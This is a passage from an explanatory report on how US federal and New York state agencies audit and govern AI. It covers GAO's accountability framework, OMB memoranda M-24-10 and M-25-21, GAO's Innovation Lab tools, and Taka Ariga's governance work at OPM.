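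A separate audit of the state government, published on 3 April 2025, covered the agencies for the elderly, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. It called central guidance and oversight "inadequate", according to Government Technology. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reported that the state was using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reported that the state's policy was short and unclear, and that agencies largely had to work out their duties for themselves. The state has since asked agencies to report AI that directly affects the public, but Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had publicly reported any.

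GAO's influence on these audits is uncertain. City & State and Smart Cities Dive don't mention its framework in their accounts of the follow-up. The comptroller's concerns about data quality, bias and monitoring closely match the framework's practices, but an auditor could have taken them from many other guides.

### Audits against binding rules

Federal auditors now have firmer standards than a voluntary framework. In May 2026 the Agriculture Department's inspector general judged the department against OMB's requirements and found that it had missed deadlines for updating its AI policies and for protecting its most critical systems. ExecutiveGov reported that 73 of the department's 82 AI use cases lacked authorisation to operate. The auditors could check for authorisation without having to argue about what good practice would be.

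The law also requires agencies to publish inventories. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reported that GAO found the Small Business Administration had published none from 2021 to 2024. Even a complete public inventory can omit many AI uses. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, but GAO found that 65 of them, just over half, were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

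Rules of this kind are easy to audit, but checking compliance mostly shows whether an agency has a list, a policy or an approval. Auditors can learn more about how well the system works from the framework's questions about data and performance.

### Generative AI and agents

In 2021 Ariga told AFCEA that the framework would change with experience. Khakoo-Mausel expected versions for particular uses, perhaps with modified procedures. By September 2026 GAO had not added any such version to the framework's web page, although it had said elsewhere that oversight "needs to evolve" as agencies adopt generative AI.

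GAO's 2026 AI strategy sets stricter rules for its own staff, who must review AI-generated content before using it in an audit, ground it in sources that others can verify, and disclose it. Auditors could easily turn these rules into questions for other agencies. For example, they could sample AI-written summaries, trace each factual statement to its source, and count the statements without support. The framework's practices on outputs and human supervision allow such a test but don't describe it.

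The framework is harder to apply to agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions to complete a task. The governance practices still apply, since an agent needs a goal and someone responsible for it. But errors accumulate as they do in the two-model claims system, over many more steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete about 67% of 20-step tasks without an error (0.98 to the power of 20). GAO's advice to test the whole system therefore matters more for agents than for the prediction models of 2021.

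An agent can also do harm by acting, such as by deleting a record or sending a letter to the wrong person. The auditor would want a list of the actions the agent may take without asking and a log of every action it took. The existing practices on specifications, supervision and traceability could cover both, but GAO wrote the matching procedures before agencies had agents to audit. In its strategy, GAO promises to train staff in the latest methods for auditing agencies' AI, so audit teams may well develop such tests themselves before GAO publishes a new edition of the framework.

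## How did Ariga run AI work himself, at GAO and at OPM?

Ariga's Innovation Lab was building AI tools for GAO's own staff while GAO's auditors were examining Homeland Security's records. He described the lab's work to the Committee on House Administration on 30 January 2024, eight days before GAO published the Homeland Security audit. By September 2024 he had moved to OPM, which had to follow OMB's rules on AI.

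### The Innovation Lab's eight projects

Ariga ran the lab almost like a start-up. His team had to build cloud infrastructure from scratch, create secure places to test AI and develop new procurement rules, according to *Taka Ariga Says Government Must Reimagine AI, Not Just Automate Old Systems* (2026), CAIO Connect Podcast's press release for an interview with him. The hardest part was persuading a sceptical audit office to change how it worked.

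In the testimony, GAO said that it chose projects for their relevance to its mission, their feasibility and the resources they needed, and it listed eight. The last column of the table shows each project's status two years later, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026).

| Project | January 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting public comments and other text by theme | Late-stage prototype | Operational |
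| Summarising legislation that requires GAO to do an audit | Late-stage prototype | Operational |
| Copyediting in GAO's house style | Late-stage prototype | Not listed |
| Answering questions about GAO's published work | Early-stage prototype | Not listed separately |
| Summarising comments in the staff survey | Early-stage prototype | Operational |
| Matching GAO's work to Congress's interests | Early-stage prototype | Early-stage prototype |
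| Extended reality glasses for auditors | Concept | Not listed |
| Handling IT requests and internal policy questions | Concept | Concept |

Three of the eight had gone into use. GAO may have dropped the three missing projects or folded some into its general generative AI tool for staff, which was still a late-stage prototype in March 2026. Two other tools were operational by then. One extracts information from documents such as PDFs into tables. The other searches audits of organisations that receive federal money. Ariga had presented that one earlier as Project FACET, and MeriTalk reported that he told an audience at an IBM event it could predict which problems were likely to persist. GAO's list labels the tools "operational" but gives no error rates or numbers of users, so it shows little about how well they work.

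### How the chat tool answers a question

At the same event, Ariga described Project Galileo, a large language model that GAO had installed on its own computers to control what went in and out. He said retraining such a model would have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so GAO applied a pre-trained one to its own reports.

GAO listed retrieval-augmented generation as a technique for the chat tool. In a typical system, software cuts the reports into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks what GAO has found about improper Medicaid payments, the software converts the question the same way and compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q is the question's list and p is the passage's. A score close to 1 means the two lists point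 in nearly the same direction. The software then puts the highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt and tells it to answer from them, with citations. GAO can add a new report without retraining the model.

The search can return an old report whose findings a later one has superseded, and the model can misstate a passage that the search correctly found. A reader who follows the citation will probably catch the misstatement but may miss the outdated report, because the citation leads to a genuine GAO finding. Under the framework, GAO should test the search and the model's writing separately and then test the whole tool.

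On Pondering AI, Ariga described several precautions from his time at the lab. The team used sources it trusted, mainly GAO's reports and Congress's legislative website. It wanted the model to get the user's approval for a plan before searching, then explain how it reached its answer and remind the user to check it. A model can give a plausible but wrong account of its own reasoning, so citations are a better safeguard than its explanation.

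### Did GAO follow its own framework?

GAO told the committee that its projects followed the framework's principles and that it was drawing lessons from them for its audits of other agencies. The testimony contains no test results, risk assessments or data records for any of the eight projects, though GAO's auditors would have asked another agency for such documents if it had made the same statement.

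In its AI strategy of August 2026, GAO promised to hold itself to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits. It also rated its own progress in five areas as foundational, developing or advanced. One area, data and infrastructure, was foundational, and the other four were developing. GAO still had to create a system for recording where the data in its AI projects came from, two and a half years after finding that CISA failed on the same practice. It had yet to set its risk appetite for AI, although auditors who follow the framework ask other agencies about their risk tolerance. It also needed ways to track each project's costs and benefits.

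These are gaps in agency-wide procedures, and the lab may have kept better records for its own projects. GAO planned to borrow from the lab's templates and dashboards, which suggests that the lab was ahead of the rest of the agency. Still, the public record shows only that GAO used the framework as a guide and had not finished implementing it.

Building AI plausibly made GAO better at auditing it. According to FedScoop, Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, told a House subcommittee that GAO was trying to work out how to do both. Ariga contributed to the Homeland Security audit, and GAO's internal AI community has working groups on auditing AI. But the Homeland Security auditors did not run their own tests, so it is hard to tell what they learned from the lab.

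In his testimony, Ariga said he had "engaged with" the New York state auditor's office "as it implemented" the framework. This makes it more likely that the framework influenced the New York audits, though it doesn't show which of their findings came from it.

### Ariga's posts at OPM

On 20 September 2024, CDO Magazine reported Ariga's appointment as OPM's chief data officer. Dille, who covered the appointment for MeriTalk, wrote that OPM's job advertisement had said the data officer would also be chief AI officer. But Ariga did not hold the AI post when OPM wrote its first plan for governing AI that month. OPM had made its chief information officer the acting chief AI officer in December 2023 and intended to hire a full-time one who would report to the chief data officer (OPM, 2024).

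Ariga later took on the AI role. GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Navigates AI Governance Through People* listed him as chief data officer, acting chief AI officer and director of enterprise data and AI. He had left the AI post by September 2025, when Perryn Ashmore, as acting chief AI officer, prepared OPM's next plan.

OPM attributed the design of its 2024 arrangements to a group under the acting chief AI officer, the senior adviser for technology and the deputy chief of staff, so it would be wrong to credit Ariga with it. He may have contributed to the final stages, since he recalled on Pondering AI that "we were in the process of developing a compliance plan" early in his time at OPM.

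### What M-24-10 required

OPM wrote the plan to comply with M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which OMB issued on 28 March 2024. Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. The 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to set up an AI governance board. Agencies had to keep an inventory of their AI uses and follow minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or safety.

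Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 5 of 40 had published the plans that an earlier executive order required. Of the chief AI officers whom agencies had named publicly, 89% already had another major job. Wang and colleagues questioned whether such officials could give AI enough attention, a concern that also applied to Ariga, who held three titles.

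The minimum practices overlap with the framework, but the framework is voluntary. M-24-10 required agencies to check that a system worked in real-world conditions before relying on it, and to have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The framework covers testing in more detail. For monitoring, M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year and after major changes. GAO set no fixed interval and asked agencies to define how much drift they would accept. An agency could therefore hold its annual review on time and still lack the drift limits that GAO's auditors would look for.

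Under M-24-10, an agency had to stop using a system that broke the rules unless it had a waiver or an extension, whereas an agency that falls short of the framework risks only a critical audit report. Like the framework, M-24-10 set no numerical standard for accuracy or fairness.

### How OPM governed its AI

OPM adapted its data board to create an AI Governance Board, which was chaired by the deputy director and had to meet at least twice a year. A smaller Chief AI Officer Advisory Group did the detailed work. It included technical staff and experts in law, privacy, security and ethics, and it reviewed each project at five phases: initial evaluation, research, pilot, production and retirement. A project needed the board's approval to enter the pilot phase, and both bodies would review systems in production every year. Three members of the advisory group, from the legal, privacy and diversity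 offices, drafted the assessment of whether a project affected rights or safety. The chief AI officer decided on waivers.

This division of labour made sense, since a board that might meet only twice a year could not have supervised developers closely. Ariga said on Pondering AI that traditional monthly meetings on all of an agency's risks might leave him five minutes for AI. He said a smaller group at OPM met every two weeks and could order changes or stop a project. This was probably the advisory group, though he didn't name it.

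OPM also planned to detect AI systems in its own environment that were missing from its inventory. Soon after he arrived, Ariga asked the IT staff to scan the agency's network traffic, and they found people using 55 outside AI services. He had all 55 blocked, which he said "did not make a lot of friends for me", and OPM quickly set up an internal chatbot as an alternative.

The number 55 counts services, not users or leaks, so it doesn't show how much sensitive information had left OPM. The block was still a sensible precaution because OPM holds personnel records and could not retrieve data once staff had sent them to a vendor. However, Ariga has also described government workers quietly showing him AI on their phones, where a network scan would not detect it. If an agency blocks AI services without offering a good alternative, staff may just use AI where the agency can't see it.

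### What M-25-21 kept and changed

On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum put more emphasis on rapid AI adoption and required agencies to write AI strategies. It also replaced the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories with a single one, "high-impact" AI, but kept chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and minimum risk practices. MeriTalk judged that the administration was largely pursuing the same goals, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reached the same conclusion.

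National Law Review counted waivers for high-impact AI among the main differences, along with a strong preference for American-made products. OPM had already described in 2024 how its offices could ask for waivers, and the change there was in who decided on them.

*AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025) moved that decision from the chief AI officer to the governance board. The director now chaired the board, which approved each project's move from one phase to the next and had to meet at least quarterly. The chief information officer was also chief AI officer, so the post was no longer in the data division, where OPM had meant to put it. The 2025 plan has no advisory group. If nothing replaced it, the most senior officials were paying more attention to AI, but developers could wait up to three months for a decision that Ariga's group might have made in two weeks.

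OPM had also become more enthusiastic about generative AI. It had given AI assistants to all its "knowledge workers", while its interim guidance barred them from uploading sensitive data to public models. This continued, on a larger scale, Ariga's approach of blocking outside services and providing an approved one.

M-25-21 was still in force in mid-2026. OMB supplemented it in December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers the language models that agencies buy. The White House list of OMB memoranda up to 24 June 2026 includes no later memo with AI in its title.

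Agencies decide which AI uses are high-impact, so the rules can come to cover more or fewer uses without a new memorandum. In August 2026, OPM advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants, or quality control before a job offer, is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This reading is questionable when a tool affects who gets an interview, because OPM's own 2025 plan lists access to employment among the things that can make a system high-impact. An auditor using GAO's framework could still ask about bias in such a tool, however the agency had classified it.

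### What Ariga has said since leaving government

Ariga now runs Sol Imagination, which advises public and private organisations on using data, so he has a commercial interest in much of what he recommends.

His main advice in early 2026 was to put data first. He said on Pondering AI that an organisation that is not "data-ready" is unlikely to be ready for AI. It needs accurate, machine-readable data and must explain what its terms mean. "Finding", for example, has a technical meaning in an audit report that a general-purpose model may miss. This helps to explain why OPM took the data-first approach he discussed in GovCIO Media & Research's *Taka Ariga’s Take on Scaling AI After Public Service*. He had already praised the agency's work on a data governance framework when he joined in 2024, and told GovCIO Media & Research that its AI projects were "logical (not fantastical)".

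Ariga has become impatient with prototypes. At the Innovation Lab he used to ask how many people a successful tool would help and who would maintain it, because the lab's job ended once a tool worked. GAO once studied how many new software tools it could put into full production. He said "the short answer was one", and that having 30 or 40 prototypes without a route into service was probably wasteful. GAO's list in March 2026 included five operational tools, which is hard to reconcile with that answer unless some are too small to count or GAO's capacity has grown. His warning does apply to the generative AI tool for staff, which was still a prototype.

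Ariga also thinks agencies automate too many bad processes. GAO's auditors can spend months turning their findings into a PDF report. He would rather publish the findings digitally first, perhaps through a chatbot, with the PDF as a by-product. In the May 2026 CAIO Connect interview, he said middle managers matter most to such changes because they control how work gets done.

Ariga qualifies the usual promise to keep a "human in the loop". He argued on Pondering AI that a reviewer who cannot recognise an invented citation adds little protection, and that a cybersecurity system may need to block an attack before anyone can look at it. GAO's framework allows for this.

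Ariga wants chief AI officers to involve lawyers, buyers, technologists and, where jobs are at stake, union representatives in decisions early and often. He believes good governance speeds up innovation because developers learn about problems before they have built the whole system. He also expects chief AI officers to refuse projects, and said he had built his career at GAO on "the number of no's that I tell people". Refusing projects takes authority as well as expertise. At OPM he had the power to get 55 services blocked, but he also expected to be the first to answer for any leak of sensitive data.
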